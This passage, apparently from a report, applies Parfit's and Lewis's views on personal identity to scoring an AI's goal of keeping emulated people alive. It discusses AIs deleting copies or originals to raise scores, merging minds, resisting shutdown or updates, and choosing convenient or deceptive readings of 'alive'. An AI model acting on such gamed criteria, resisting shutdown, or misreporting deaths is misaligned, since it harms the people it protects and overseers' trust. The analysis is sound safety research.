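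*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, by Briggs and Nolan, shows what could go wrong if a goal used the larger number. Six people share a cherry pie. Each would get 32 units of pleasure from their first sixth of the pie and half as much from each further sixth as from the one before, so equal shares seem best. But one of them is due to divide into 100 people next week. If there are already 100 people in that one body, giving them the whole pie would deprive the other five of 160 units in total but give each of the 100 an extra 31, or 3,100 altogether, so apparently the other five should get no pie.

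An AI deciding which patients to treat could reach a similar result. A patient could move to the front of the queue by booking 100 copies of himself for next year, even if the AI had to treat him in the one body he has now. Briggs and Nolan think the best response for someone who wants to maximise well-being may be to add up the welfare of stages instead of whole people. The patient would then count once until he was copied.

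### All of them are Nora

The remaining answer is that Nora survives as all three. Michael Cerullo calls this kind of view branching identity. On this view, consciousness and identity continue wherever psychological structure continues, even along several branches at once.

This could mean that there is still only one person, with three streams of consciousness. Parfit thinks a divided mind is at least conceivable. He imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he separates them, works out a different calculation with each, then reconnects them and writes up the better one. While working with each half, he is unaware of his thoughts in the other, but afterwards he remembers both. One person seems to have done both calculations.

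But in this case the two streams share one body and soon reunite. If they stay apart in separate bodies and develop differently, Parfit thinks it would become "intolerable" to deny that they are different people. Nora-2 would probably also consider herself a different person from Nora-1 if she learned that the AI planned to delete her and keep Nora-1.

Someone could accept that there are three people and still say that each of them is Nora. They would have to give up the ordinary logic of identity or claim that several people can together make up another. Parfit asks what would happen if two such people fought a duel. The duel might have three participants, one on each side and one on both, and a single fatal bullet might count as both a murder and a suicide. On this view, Nora didn't die when the AI copied her, but it is very hard to count how many people are left.

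Walker's person-types are another version. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading can preserve a mind only if the mind is an abstract object of this kind. If Nora-2 were deleted, the type would still exist, but she would stop thinking.

The table shows how many people have died by the second Monday under each answer.

| Answer | What the copying does | Deaths at copying | Deaths at deletion | Total |
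|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody survives branching | Ends Nora and creates three people | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the closest continuer survives | Ends Nora, because of the tie | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people shared a life | Separates them | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One person has three streams | Divides her consciousness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each of the three is Nora but they are different people, the original Nora has not died, although two of the people who continued her have. Parfit would also object to calling the copying a death in the first two rows. He says a person might lose their identity by multiplying, but that regarding this as dying is to "confuse nought with two". He compares dividing to taking a drug that doubles one's remaining years, except that the extra years run at the same time. This is persuasive about the first Monday, but there are still two deaths on the second, because the AI took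 away the years Nora-2 and Nora-3 had left.

### Two ways to keep score

A designer might try to avoid this dispute by scoring continuers directly. Let *n(i,t)* be the number of running continuers that person *i* has at time *t*. One rule gives the AI a point if at least one remains. The other gives it a point for every running branch:

$$U_{\text{one}}=\sum_i\sum_t \min\bigl(1,n(i,t)\bigr),\qquad U_{\text{all}}=\sum_i\sum_t n(i,t).$$

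Suppose the AI starts work a week before it copies Nora, checks on her once a day and stops after three weeks. These are its scores for her:

| What the AI does | At least one continuer remains | Every running branch counts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never copies her | 21 | 21 |
| Makes three and deletes two a week later | 21 | 35 |
| Makes three and keeps them all | 21 | 49 |
| Makes three and deletes all of them a week later | 14 | 28 |

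When the AI deletes Nora-2 and Nora-3, the score does not fall under the first rule. Under the second, it drops from three points a day to one.

The two rules resemble a distinction in Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*. Parfit had objected that when two people who once shared stages branch and one soon dies, the other's survival does not give the dead one what he wanted. Lewis replies that the two shared every thought before branching, so neither could want only his own survival. Their wish had to be plural, either the weak wish that at least one of them survive or the strong wish that both do. He thinks ordinary people mainly have the weak wish, because the survivor clearly gets what matters, and under the strong wish the other's death would have meant that he did not.

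The first scoring rule matches the weak wish exactly. The second differs from the strong wish because it adds up the branches, which rewards copying. The strong wish fails completely if a single branch dies. An AI scored on it would never copy anyone, because each new branch would be another way to fail.

#### When one is enough

Under the first rule, the AI may kill anyone who has another continuer running. It may also kill anyone with a recent backup, as long as it starts the backup before the next check. If it needs Nora's computer for something else, the rule gives it no reason to ask her.

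Lewis discusses a scheme that makes this sound harmless. A clinic records people's minds from time to time, and if someone dies in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. He says that anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this insurance mainly has the weak wish. He may be right, but people can want insurance against an accident without agreeing that somebody may cause one, just as people who insure their houses against fire still object to arson. The AI's score is the same whether the death is accidental or deliberate, because the same number of continuers remains.

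The rule does give the AI some reason to keep spares. Suppose each emulation has a 10% chance of failing in the next decade, independently of the others. The chance of losing every Nora is 10% with one emulation, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Deleting one of three Noras would therefore raise that chance by 0.9 percentage points, while deleting one of ten would barely change it. The AI would protect each Nora only as a spare for the others, even though each would be living her own life.

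#### When every branch counts

The second rule gives the AI a reason not to delete Nora-2, but a much stronger reason to make more of her. In the table's last row, the AI scores more by tripling Nora for a week and then destroying all three than by leaving her alone for three weeks. Over a longer period, it would need more copies to come out ahead. A thousand Noras running for one week earn 7,000 points at one check a day, about as many as a single Nora earns in 19 years.

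The rule also stops protecting particular people, so in this respect it is no better than a goal about totals. Suppose the country has 1,000 emulated citizens and just enough computers to run them all, and Nora's mind needs half as much computing as anyone else's. The AI could delete the other 999 citizens and run about 2,000 copies of Nora, which would roughly double its score.

A goal that counts well-being instead of running time still rewards copying. Briggs and Nolan imagine a patient who has one week to live and whose hospital owns a machine for dividing people. Dividing doesn't extend anyone's life, and it leaves every resulting person in chronic pain. But each of them is still slightly more than half as well off, over a whole life, as the patient would have been without dividing. If each counts as having lived the patient's entire happy past, two such lives contain slightly more well-being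 than the undivided patient's life would have. The doctors should then keep dividing the patient until the pain nearly outweighs the good of those lives, even though each resulting person is worse off than the patient would have been if the doctors had done nothing.

Counting stages avoids this because it counts the shared past only once. But it would still favour making copies whose remaining lives were even slightly good.

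#### Protecting branches without rewarding them

A designer could combine the rules by giving the AI at most one point per person and subtracting a large penalty whenever it ended a running branch that hadn't agreed to be ended. Making a second Nora would then add almost nothing to the AI's score, apart from the value of making her survival more secure, and deleting either one without her consent would lower the score sharply. The penalty would also have to cover pausing a branch forever, or the AI could avoid it by pausing Nora and never restarting her.

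Nora might agree before the copying that two of the three Noras should accept deletion, but her agreement wouldn't be enough. All three would wake with her reluctance to die, and each would have the same reason to hope that the AI kept her. The AI would need to ask Nora-2 and Nora-3 themselves, just before the deletion, and respect a refusal. Parfit raises a closely related problem in a footnote. Someone torn between duty and desire can't settle the matter by intending that one of his branches will do his duty while the other does as he likes, because the dutiful one will wake up facing the same dilemma.

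### From a second to a year

If the AI deleted two of the three Noras, most people would care a great deal about how long the three had been apart. After one second, the surviving Nora would have everything the other two had except that second. After a week, each would have had conversations that the others knew nothing about. After a year, Nora-2 might have a new career and a husband who would not accept Nora-1 in her place.

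Each of the four answers gives the same number of deaths whether the copies are deleted a second or a year after they are made. Counting three deaths seems far too severe when a technician has started two extra emulations by mistake and immediately switched them off, and counting none seems far too lenient when the AI deletes a woman who has spent a year building a separate life.

The scoring rules do no better. The first counts no loss at any interval, and the second ranks the cases in the wrong order. If each Nora would otherwise run for fifty years, deleting two after one second loses almost 100 years of running time, while deleting them after a year loses 98. The AI would therefore treat deleting Nora-2 after a year, when she has a husband and career, as a slightly smaller loss than deleting her after one second.

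A more sensible measure would consider how much of a branch exists nowhere else, which would be almost nothing a second after copying and a great deal after a year. This measure fits Parfit's view of the Branch-Line Case in *Reasons and Persons*, in which a faulty scanner makes a replica of him on Mars but damages his heart so badly that he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit argues that it is a mistake to regard this prospect as almost as bad as ordinary death, though he thinks it is natural to do so.

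Parfit is more convincing about what the man leaves behind than about what the man faces. The replica can finish the book, but the man on Earth will still lose consciousness and never regain it. After a week, Nora-2 is in the same position. Nora-1 has the same childhood and plans as Nora-2, which is a real comfort, but she will also have experiences that Nora-2 will not. How much this should trouble Nora-2 depends on whether survival requires more than psychological continuity, and even that continuity doesn't run from Nora-2's last day to Nora-1's next one. Parfit says the chain must run in one direction through time, so two branches are not continuous with each other merely because they share a past.

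A minimum age for protection would invite abuse. If the AI recorded no loss for branches it deleted within a day, it could start 100 Noras every morning, put them to work and delete them every night. It would end 36,500 one-day lives a year without recording any deaths. The designer would have to limit the total, as with the widow's nightly edits.

### Merging two people into one

Fusion is Parfit's term for the reverse of division. In his example, two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up who seems to remember both lives. For emulations, an AI would combine two programs instead of two bodies. Memories might fit together fairly easily, since someone can remember both visiting Paris and never leaving Wales if he knows which memories came from whom. Desires are harder to combine. Parfit imagines one person who likes the architect Palladio and plans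 to visit Venice, and another who likes the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The merged person can have both tastes and make both trips. But if one loves red hair and always votes Conservative, and the other hates red hair and always votes Labour, the merged person will be a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

Parfit thinks it would be less absurd to regard fusion as death than to regard division that way, because the merged person is not wholly like either original. He still thinks the analogy with death is poor. Many people welcome treatments that change some of their desires, and only "the very self-satisfied" would think of such changes as death. He also compares choosing a partner for fusion to choosing someone to marry. The two could check that they were compatible, perhaps through a trial fusion.

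These comparisons work best for similar people who want to merge. A patient usually accepts treatment to get rid of traits she dislikes, whereas fusion removes any traits that conflict with the other person's. Married people can also disagree, spend time apart or divorce, but after a fusion nobody is left who could want to separate for the sake of only one of them.

Suppose the AI merges Nora and a stranger, Omar, into Mo. Nora and Omar each normally have 4,000 direct psychological connections from one day to the next. Mo keeps all their memories, but 400 of Nora's other connections and 400 of Omar's cancel out. That leaves Mo with 3,600 connections to each of them, well above the 2,000 that strong connectedness requires. So Mo is psychologically continuous with both, and the number of losses depends on how the goal counts them.

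| How the goal counts | Losses | Why |
|---|---:|---|
| Nobody survives if there is a rival | 2 | Mo continues both Nora and Omar, who lived at the same time |
| Closest continuer, checked in both directions | 1 or 2 | Mo is whichever of them contributed more, or neither if they contributed equally |
| Two people now share a life | 0 | Nora and Omar have the same stages from now on |
| Both of them are Mo | 0 | Each of them continues as Mo |
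| Either scoring rule | 0 | Nora and Omar each have one running continuer |

The closest-continuer theory needs the check in both directions because Mo is the closest continuer of both Nora and Omar. Without the two-way check, Nora and Omar would both be identical to Mo and therefore to each other, although they had never met. The criterion in the fourth row has the same problem. Lewis's account, in the third row, avoids it by allowing two people to share their last stages, just as they can share their first.

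Under both scoring rules, the AI gets two points a day for running one mind. If it could combine the memories of all 1,000 citizens in a single program, and memories alone provided enough connections, it would get 1,000 points a day and could use nearly all the computers for something else. The score would show no losses, even though only one person would be left, with no one to talk to. The score also doesn't depend on whether a mind holding so many lives could still think clearly, which is unknown.

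A designer could prevent this by matching each running mind to at most one person and each person to at most one running mind. The AI would then get one point for Mo and record one loss, but it could not determine whether it had lost Nora or Omar, since Mo would count equally well as either. That sounds odd as a claim about who died, but unlike the other rules, it reflects that there were two people who could each have fifty more years of experience before the merger and only one after it.

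Merging looks much better as an alternative to deletion. After the three Noras had spent a week apart, the AI could combine them into one woman who remembered all three weeks. They would have very few conflicting desires, because they had been the same until the previous Monday. This resembles Parfit's maths exam, with a week instead of a few minutes, and the Noras seem to lose only the chance to go on living separately. Under the non-branching clause, three people would still have ended, since each had rivals who also continued into the merged woman. Lewis would say that three people who had shared their lives until that Monday shared them again after the merger.

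The same operation would be more troubling after a year. By then, Nora-2 may intend to stay with her husband while Nora-3 intends to move abroad with someone else. If the intentions are equally strong, Parfit's method would cancel both. The merged woman might remember loving two people but not want to live with either.

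## Scoring survival by degree

The scores so far count each later being as either a full continuer or not a continuer at all. That suits identity, which people usually regard as all or nothing. Parfit argued that identity isn't what people have reason to care about when they care about surviving. If he is right, a designer can set R to a relation other than identity, including one that comes in degrees.

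### What division leaves intact

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit bases his argument on the double transplant, in which each half of a man's brain goes into a different body.

1. If only one transplant succeeded, the man would survive, so his relation to the person who woke up would contain everything that matters in survival.
2. If both succeed, he has the same relation to each of the two people.
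3. Whether a relation contains what matters depends on the relation itself, not on what happens to somebody else.
4. So his relation to each of the two people contains what matters.
5. He is not identical to either of them.
6. So identity is not what matters.

The argument relies heavily on its third step, which resembles a requirement Williams placed on identity, that whether a future person will be me must depend only on how that person is related to me. Parfit thinks no plausible criterion of identity can meet all of Williams's requirements. He imagines a traveller who teletransports to Mars, while scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, receive the same data. If survival rules out branching, the traveller stops existing as soon as the scientists make a second replica, however far away they are. Parfit concludes that the requirement applies to what matters, not to identity. The traveller's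 relation to the man on Mars is equally good whatever happens on Io.

Lewis would reject the fifth step, since he thinks two people shared the man's body from the start. Parfit thinks that once we know how the man is related to the two people, there is nothing left to find out. He compares the case to the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881. Someone could know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether the old party survived. He thinks "neither of them is him" is the best description of the divided man, but that it adds no further fact about what happened to him.

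Parfit allows that division could be worse than ordinary survival in some ways and better in others. If a man divided, both resulting people would want to write the same book, and the woman who loved him couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. But if he had wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, he could have one successor in each career. A critic might object that the man wanted to be a novelist himself. Parfit replies that fulfilling the ambition can't depend on whether we decide to call the novelist "him". This reply will only persuade someone who already accepts that there is no further fact about whether the novelist is him.

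Parfit (1993) discusses a shorter argument that Lewis attributed to him. In this argument, identity can't be what matters because relation R is what matters and R has a different logic from identity. Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit couldn't just assume that R is what matters. The longer argument doesn't rely on that assumption, because it starts from a single transplant that most people would count as survival.

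But the longer argument also doesn't show, by itself, that uploading preserves what matters. Each of the two people has half of the man's own working brain, so his psychological continuity with them has its normal cause. A brain theorist could accept every step and conclude that what matters is keeping enough of one's brain working, even if it is divided between several people. Extending the argument to emulations requires Parfit's separate claim that the cause of continuity hardly matters.

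### Johnston's reply

Mark Johnston accepts much of what Parfit says about division but denies that we can learn anything from it about ordinary life. In *Johnston on Fission*, Garrett (2004) quotes him conceding that he would not make a significant sacrifice to ensure that only one of the transplants worked, even though he believes he would determinately survive only in that case.

According to Johnston, ordinary self-concern assumes that there is a definite answer to which future person will be oneself, and that only one person will carry on one's mental life. Division violates both assumptions, so it is unclear whether ordinary concern applies, and people have to extend it as best they can. Caring about both of the resulting people would be "a reasonable extension of self-concern in a bizarre case" and wouldn't show that identity had never mattered. Similarly, a club might award two cups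 after a dead heat even though it cared who won.

Garrett thinks Johnston hasn't shown that self-concern depends on having only one continuer. So far everyone has had at most one, but that could be a fact about the world and not a condition of self-concern. He adds that in borderline cases of identity something is usually missing, while in division everything is present twice.

These objections are fair, but they don't establish Parfit's conclusion. He still has to show that whatever justifies concern in the strange case also justifies it in the normal one. He can explain both cases with a single relation, while Johnston needs identity for the normal case and an extension of it for the strange one. That is a reason to prefer Parfit's account, but not a decisive one.

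Johnston also argues against the principle that if one fact consists in others, only those others can matter. Parfit used this principle to move from "identity consists in physical and psychological facts" to "identity doesn't matter". Johnston replies that if everything consists in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves, the principle implies that nothing matters (Hidalgo 2024, *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*). Yet a painting can be valuable even though its paint and canvas are not.

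Parfit responded by restricting the principle to cases where the connection is purely conceptual. Someone who knows that a small group of trees is growing on a hill learns nothing new on hearing that the hill has a copse, but someone who knows about every particle in a man still has a great deal to learn about him. Johnston answered that identity isn't like the copse, because the claim that it consists in bodily and psychological facts depends partly on evidence. Parfit himself had said that good evidence of reincarnation would count against that claim. Hidalgo thinks Johnston wins this exchange, although he defends a more radical Buddhist version of Parfit's view. The argument from division doesn't use the principle, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

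Kantian critics say that even if Parfit is right about what identity is, people have practical reasons to set his theory aside when deciding what to do. Anomaly, in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these critics' arguments fail. Even if the arguments succeeded for a person planning her own life, they would give less guidance to an AI making decisions about her life.

Parfit and Johnston disagree least about an AI that copies people. Both would tell someone facing division to care about each branch roughly as she would about her future self. They can disagree about a woman whose brain stays healthy while an AI overwrites her mind. Parfit would say that most of what mattered to her is gone, but someone who follows Johnston can still say that if she is the same person, that itself matters.

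### Connectedness times wellbeing

Parfit's view that connectedness matters as well as continuity gives a reason to score survival by degree, because connectedness can weaken gradually. A graded score would also avoid the cutoff at the 2,000th connection, where losing one more memory changed a patient's status from alive to dead. Division gives no direct reason for a graded score, because both of the resulting people are fully connected to the original.

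The most explicit recent attempt to build an objective this way comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, a paper from June. An agent has an identity pattern *u*, made up of the memories, traits, relationships and projects that shape what it cares about. Its interest in any outcome is

$$S_u=\sum_i c_u(i)\,w(i).$$

Here *i* runs over every being that has wellbeing, *w(i)* is how well that being is doing, and *c<sub>u</sub>(i)* is how much of the pattern *u* it carries. The equation works with any theory of wellbeing. Egoism is the case in which *c* is 1 for the agent as it is now running and 0 for everyone else. Utilitarianism is the case in which *c* is 1 for every sentient creature. Hendrycks thinks the right setting of *c* lies between these two cases.

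Most of the difficulty is in measuring *c*. Hendrycks pictures a pattern as a mosaic of tiles, each a piece of information. He wants private memories to count for more than common knowledge, so he uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Simply counting the tiles that two minds share, which corresponds to their mutual information (how much you can learn about one from the other), would make every chatbot that speaks English and can do arithmetic closely connected to every other.

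The Shapley value works as if the carriers arrived one at a time. Each gets credit for what it adds to the part of the pattern that earlier arrivals have already supplied, and its share is the average over every possible order. If two computers hold the same memory, each arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Writing φ<sub>i</sub>(u) for this share and *H(u)* for the total information in the pattern, connectedness is

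$$c_u(i)=\frac{\phi_i(u)}{H(u)}.$$

If the tiles are independent of one another, this reduces to something much easier to calculate:

$$c_u(i)=\sum_{X}\frac{H(X)}{n(X)\,H(u)}.$$

The sum covers the tiles that *i* shares with the pattern, *H(X)* is the size of tile *X*, and *n(X)* is the number of active beings that carry it.

An AI might have ten equal tiles, of which four are private memories and six are skills it shares with two other AIs. Its connectedness to its own pattern is (4 + 6/3)/10 = 0.6, and the other two AIs are each connected to that pattern by 0.2. If someone starts an exact copy, the private tiles have two carriers and the skills have four. The original and the copy then score 0.35 each, and the other two AIs score 0.15 each. The scores add up to 1 both before and after the copying.

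Hendrycks also estimates the shares for a typical human. The person herself gets 0.577, her spouse 0.093, her only child 0.085 and each parent 0.026. A stranger from the same culture gets less than a hundred-billionth. He presents the figures as illustrations based partly on guesses about how much time people spend together and how fast memories fade.

The equation is useful for an AI that preserves minds because it doesn't reward archiving everyone as stored scans, which have no wellbeing and aren't active carriers. Unlike a score that counts only running time, it also gives the AI no reason to keep someone alive through decades of agony.

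Hendrycks leaves open whether the measure of survival should cover all information or only psychological contents. He also notes that ordinary information theory assigns a lot of information to random noise, such as television static, and suggests measuring organised structure instead. Even that measure could fail to reflect what people care about, because a woman's detailed memory of her route to work may contain far more information than her love for her daughter.

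Hendrycks accounts for the future by adding up connected wellbeing over time. He expects connectedness to fade automatically because of the data processing inequality, a theorem about information passing along a chain. But under that theorem, later stages can contain just as much information about the start as earlier ones did, though never more. An emulation on well-maintained computers could therefore carry the same tiles for a very long time.

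### Copying, forking and updating

Suppose an AI makes a thousand identical instances of itself for a coding task and shuts down 999 when they finish. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. The play survives unless someone shreds the last copy too. He thinks deleting redundant instances is closer to closing browser tabs than to killing 999 people, since nothing unique disappears.

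Deletion becomes more serious once instances start to have different conversations and memories. An instance that has run separately for long enough has a pattern of its own and may have reason to resist shutdown. Hendrycks therefore recommends merging or deleting temporary instances early.

He treats updates as growth if they add abilities while keeping an AI's character and memories, and as destruction followed by replacement if they wipe those out. An AI that accepted his equation would welcome the first kind of update and resist the second. He argues that such AIs would be less dangerous than egoists, because they would mostly resist the loss of every connected model and not each shutdown. Deep shared histories with particular humans would also make those humans' wellbeing part of the AI's own interest. The equation doesn't establish whether developers can give an AI this pattern of concern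 and keep it stable.

### The original and the happier copy

Hendrycks's equation describes an agent's own interest. He doesn't offer it as a rule for an AI that protects other people, so that application and the arithmetic below are this report's own.

Let *u* be the pattern of Nora, the emulation, whose wellbeing is 1. The AI makes an identical copy of her and gives it a more pleasant place to live, so its wellbeing is 2. At first, Nora and the copy have all the same tiles, apart from a few moments' experience, and each gets half the credit.

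| What the AI does | Original's share | Copy's share | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never copies Nora | 1 | none | 1 |
| Keeps both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Deletes the copy | 1 | none | 1 |
| Deletes the original | none | 1 | 2 |
| Keeps both and makes the original equally happy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

When the AI deletes Nora, the original, her copy becomes the only carrier and receives her share of the credit. Because the copy is happier, the total rises from 1.5 to 2, which gives the AI a reason to kill Nora. It could raise the total just as much by improving her life, but that might use resources, while deleting her would free a computer.

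For identical copies, the score is their average wellbeing, so removing any copy below the average raises the score. With a thousand copies of Nora, the AI would score highest by keeping only the happiest.

Hendrycks uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose in an appendix on population ethics. Philosophers have long worried that adding up wellbeing would favour an enormous population of barely happy people over a smaller one of very happy people. He shows that if *M* barely happy strangers join a flourishing community of *N*, the change in the community's score from the generic information they share is

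$$\Delta S\approx -\,g\,(w_{\text{high}}-w_{\text{low}})\,\frac{M}{N+M},$$

where *g* is the fraction of the community's pattern that this information makes up. The result is negative because the newcomers take credit away from happier people. This is a good reason not to create them. But suppose they already exist. If *N* is 1,000, *M* is 9,000, a tenth of the pattern is generic, and the two levels of wellbeing are 10 and 1, their arrival lowers the score by about 0.81. Removing them would raise it by the same amount, as long as they carried nothing distinctive. Hendrycks discusses only whether to add them.

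The equation is less alarming as an account of self-interest. The original might accept deletion because she cares as much about the copy's happiness as about her own. But most people would not, and an AI protecting Nora would be making the choice for her.

The equation also departs from Parfit, who argued that what matters in someone's relation to a future person can't depend on events elsewhere. Under the equation's Shapley measure, starting a copy halves the original's connectedness to her own pattern, even if the copy is on Io and she never hears of it. Hendrycks says that penalising redundancy isn't essential to eigenism and that there may be better measures.

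Parfit also denied that separate branches are continuous with each other, although *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that his definitions commit him to links between them. Hendrycks accepts such links and extends self-concern to other carriers that exist at the same time. This lets the copy's happiness make up for the original's death, though it is hard to see why it should if the original will experience none of that happiness.

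### What could stop the deletion

Hendrycks's account suggests that the original becomes safer as the two lives diverge, but this depends on which pattern the AI uses. If it keeps scoring Nora's pattern as it was on the day she was copied, that pattern won't include her later experiences. Ten years of separate life would then protect her only if the copy had forgotten things that she remembered.

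The AI could instead score the original's current pattern. Let *d* be the share of it that only she carries. Keeping both gives

$$\frac{1+d}{2}\cdot 1+\frac{1-d}{2}\cdot 2,$$

and deleting her gives 2(1 − *d*). Deletion stops paying once *d* is above one third. If a twentieth of her pattern were new after a year apart, the AI would still gain by killing her, with a score of 1.9 instead of 1.475. And if the copy were ten times as happy as she was, she would be safe only when more than 82% of her pattern existed nowhere else. Divergence therefore makes killing her more expensive without ruling it out.

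Her value as a spare helps in a similar way. Assume the two emulations are identical and equally happy, and each again has an independent 10% chance of failing within a decade. Keeping both then gives an expected score of 0.99 at the end of the decade, compared with 0.9 for keeping one. But this advantage disappears once the copy is about 22% happier.

Hendrycks proposes an optional protection parameter, *p*, set for each carrier according to how hard it would be to replace. At *p* = 1, the score uses the logarithm of wellbeing, which falls toward minus infinity as wellbeing approaches zero. If death counts as zero, he says, no gain to others could justify sacrificing that carrier, which would amount to something like an absolute right. But he sets *p* near 0 for a redundant digital clone, so an original with an exact copy would get almost no protection. The right also disappears in his fuller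 formula, which allows for negative wellbeing. It uses ln(*w* + 1), which equals 0 when *w* is 0, so even an irreplaceable person's death becomes a finite loss.

A separate rule against killing would protect the original immediately, however similar the two were and however happy the copy was. Hendrycks thinks people have strong reasons not to harm one another directly, because everyone benefits from a society that condemns cruelty. An AI that could delete Nora in secret might have much less to lose, so the designer would have to build in the rule. The rule would also have to cover neglect, because the score would still be higher without the original. If the AI were only forbidden to delete her, the score would give it no reason to repair her computer when it began to fail.

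Giving every carrier full credit for every tile it carries would remove the incentive to delete the original. The two Noras would score 1 + 2 = 3, and deleting the original would reduce this to 2. But this change would bring back the reward for making more copies, which Hendrycks wanted the Shapley measure to prevent.

The scoring rule could also divide the credit equally between the original and the copy, and never transfer one's share to the other after a death. Copying alone wouldn't increase the total, and deleting the original would lower it by 0.5. But if the original died in an accident, the copy would still count for only half as much as a citizen who had never been copied, even though the copy's life was just as full. A designer might let credit pass to survivors after accidents but not after killings. The AI would then gain from accidents and need a separate reason to prevent them.

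### Buying happiness with identity

Multiplying wellbeing by connectedness causes problems even without copies. Suppose the grieving widow's wellbeing is 0.3 and her connectedness to her own pattern is 1, ignoring other people's shares. If an AI replaced half of her pattern with a cheerful stranger's and raised her wellbeing to 1, the score would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Hendrycks distinguishes growth from self-betrayal, in which someone gives up their values for comfort and the rewards go to a person who is no longer much like them. But his equation only discounts those rewards, so self-betrayal still raises the score if they are large enough.

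Otsuka (2016) agrees that it can be rational to anticipate someone else's experiences, but distinguishes changing into somebody else from merely being replaced by somebody else. A measure that records only how much of a pattern each being carries gives both cases the same score whenever the overlap is equal.

When wellbeing is negative, an AI can improve the score without relieving any pain. If Nora is in terrible pain, with a wellbeing of −10, the score is −10. Erasing half of her pattern improves it to −5, because the pain now belongs to someone less connected to her. Making nine identical copies whose wellbeing is 0 improves it to −1, because she now has only a tenth of the credit. Williams's captive, who learned that he would lose his memories before being tortured, would still have feared the torture.

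A designer could avoid these results by scoring continuation and wellbeing separately and adding the two scores. Each person would earn up to 1 point for how much of their pattern survived, and the AI would also count the wellbeing of every being at full weight. Erasing Nora's memories would lower the score without reducing her pain, and deleting her when she had a happier copy would lower it from 4 to 3. But the AI could raise the score by creating happy beings, whoever they were, and enough of them could outweigh the loss of everyone it was supposed to protect.

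## How an AI could come to hold a convenient criterion

Every score so far is based on the assumption that a designer chooses R and the AI applies it. If the designer leaves R vague, or training doesn't settle it, the AI may end up with a criterion that nobody chose. The resources needed to satisfy each criterion could then influence which one it gets, because an AI that counts uploads as survivors can "keep everyone alive" without providing food, houses or hospitals.

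A convenient criterion is an identity criterion that an AI holds because it makes the AI's goals easier to satisfy, not because there are good reasons for it. Three hypothetical AIs each destructively upload a country's citizens and report that nobody has died.

- Alpha weighed the arguments and accepted psychological continuity with any reliable cause. It would have accepted this even if uploading had been the expensive option. If uploading kills people, Alpha has made an honest philosophical error.
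- Beta believes that uploading kills people and reports the opposite. Beta is lying.
- Gamma believes its report, but it would have believed the opposite if bodies had been cheaper to look after than computers. Gamma holds a convenient criterion.

An auditor who could read the AIs' beliefs would see that Beta doesn't believe what it reports. The auditor couldn't tell Alpha from Gamma, because both believe what they report and differ only in what their beliefs depend on. A convenient criterion can also be true. If minds do survive uploading, Gamma is right by luck, because it would have been just as confident if uploading were fatal.

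### A goal that leaves R open

Suppose the government's instruction says only to keep everyone alive. If the AI treats several readings of "alive" as acceptable, it can choose a reading at the same time as it chooses a plan:

$$\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \max_{a}\ \bigl[\,U_R(a)-C(a)\,\bigr].$$

Here *a* is a plan, *C(a)* is its cost in points, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of readings that the AI considers acceptable. Over a century, leaving 1,000 citizens in their bodies earned about 40,000 points, and storing them as scans earned 100,000 if records counted. If a century of food and medicine costs 10,000 points and storage costs 1,000, the first plan nets 30,000 points and the second nets 99,000. An AI that is allowed to choose its own reading therefore chooses the one under which records count. The formula has no term for whether a reading is correct.

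Companies similarly look for the definition of "resident" that lowers their tax bill, although they expect a court to check the definition.

A capable AI would probably know that the government didn't mean files on a disk. Running emulations are a more likely problem, because the ministers may never have thought about them and the AI could find respectable philosophers who count them as survivors.

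A designer could try to close the gap by defining R through a test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) proposes something like this for AI personality clones, which are AI imitations of particular people. It splits "is this the same person?" into three questions and answers each with protocols that specify how long the test lasts, how deep the interaction goes and who judges. This makes sense for research because it turns a vague question into several measurable ones. But if the test were part of an AI's goal, the AI would have an incentive to meet the easiest protocol. An imitation that satisfies an acquaintance for five minutes is much easier to make than one that satisfies a husband for a year. According to the framework, the hardest thing to clone will be that things have been at stake for the person, which no short conversation would reveal.

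### What ordinary lives leave undecided

Training might supply the right R without anybody writing it down, but ordinary lives provide surprisingly little evidence about it. Describe each case by whether the person's living body, brain and memories have continued. There are eight combinations, and nearly all everyday examples fall into two of them. Either all three have continued and people say that she is still here, or none has and people say that she has gone. A rule also has to give an answer for the other six combinations, so

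$$2^{6}=64$$

different rules fit those examples perfectly.

Illness provides two more cases. People usually say that a woman with advanced dementia is the same person, although most of her memories are gone. They often say that a permanently unconscious man is still there, although his cerebrum is gone too. Adding these cases leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules. Uploading preserves memories without the body or the brain, and eight of the 16 rules count it as survival.

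Language models are trained on novels and philosophy papers about uploading, so they have some examples beyond ordinary life. But the writers disagree, and the models learn conflicting answers from them.

An AI that picks up one of the sixteen rules by accident does not yet hold a convenient criterion, since cost had nothing to do with it. Cost comes in when the AI searches for plans. Suppose it considers 100 procedures that would all kill people, and its learned concept has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

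$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87.$$

If that procedure is cheaper than ordinary medicine, the AI will use it. A concept that is right 98% of the time can fail in practice, because the AI's search finds the mistakes that save money. The savings aren't yet the reason the AI holds the concept, but they could become the reason if developers kept training it and rewarded them.

### Translating "person" into a new picture of the world

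An AI's ontology is the set of things in its model of the world. When an AI replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal that refers to things in the old ontology may not be well defined in the new one, and the AI then can't plan until it has translated the goal. De Blanc (2011) describes this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* and calls it an ontological crisis.

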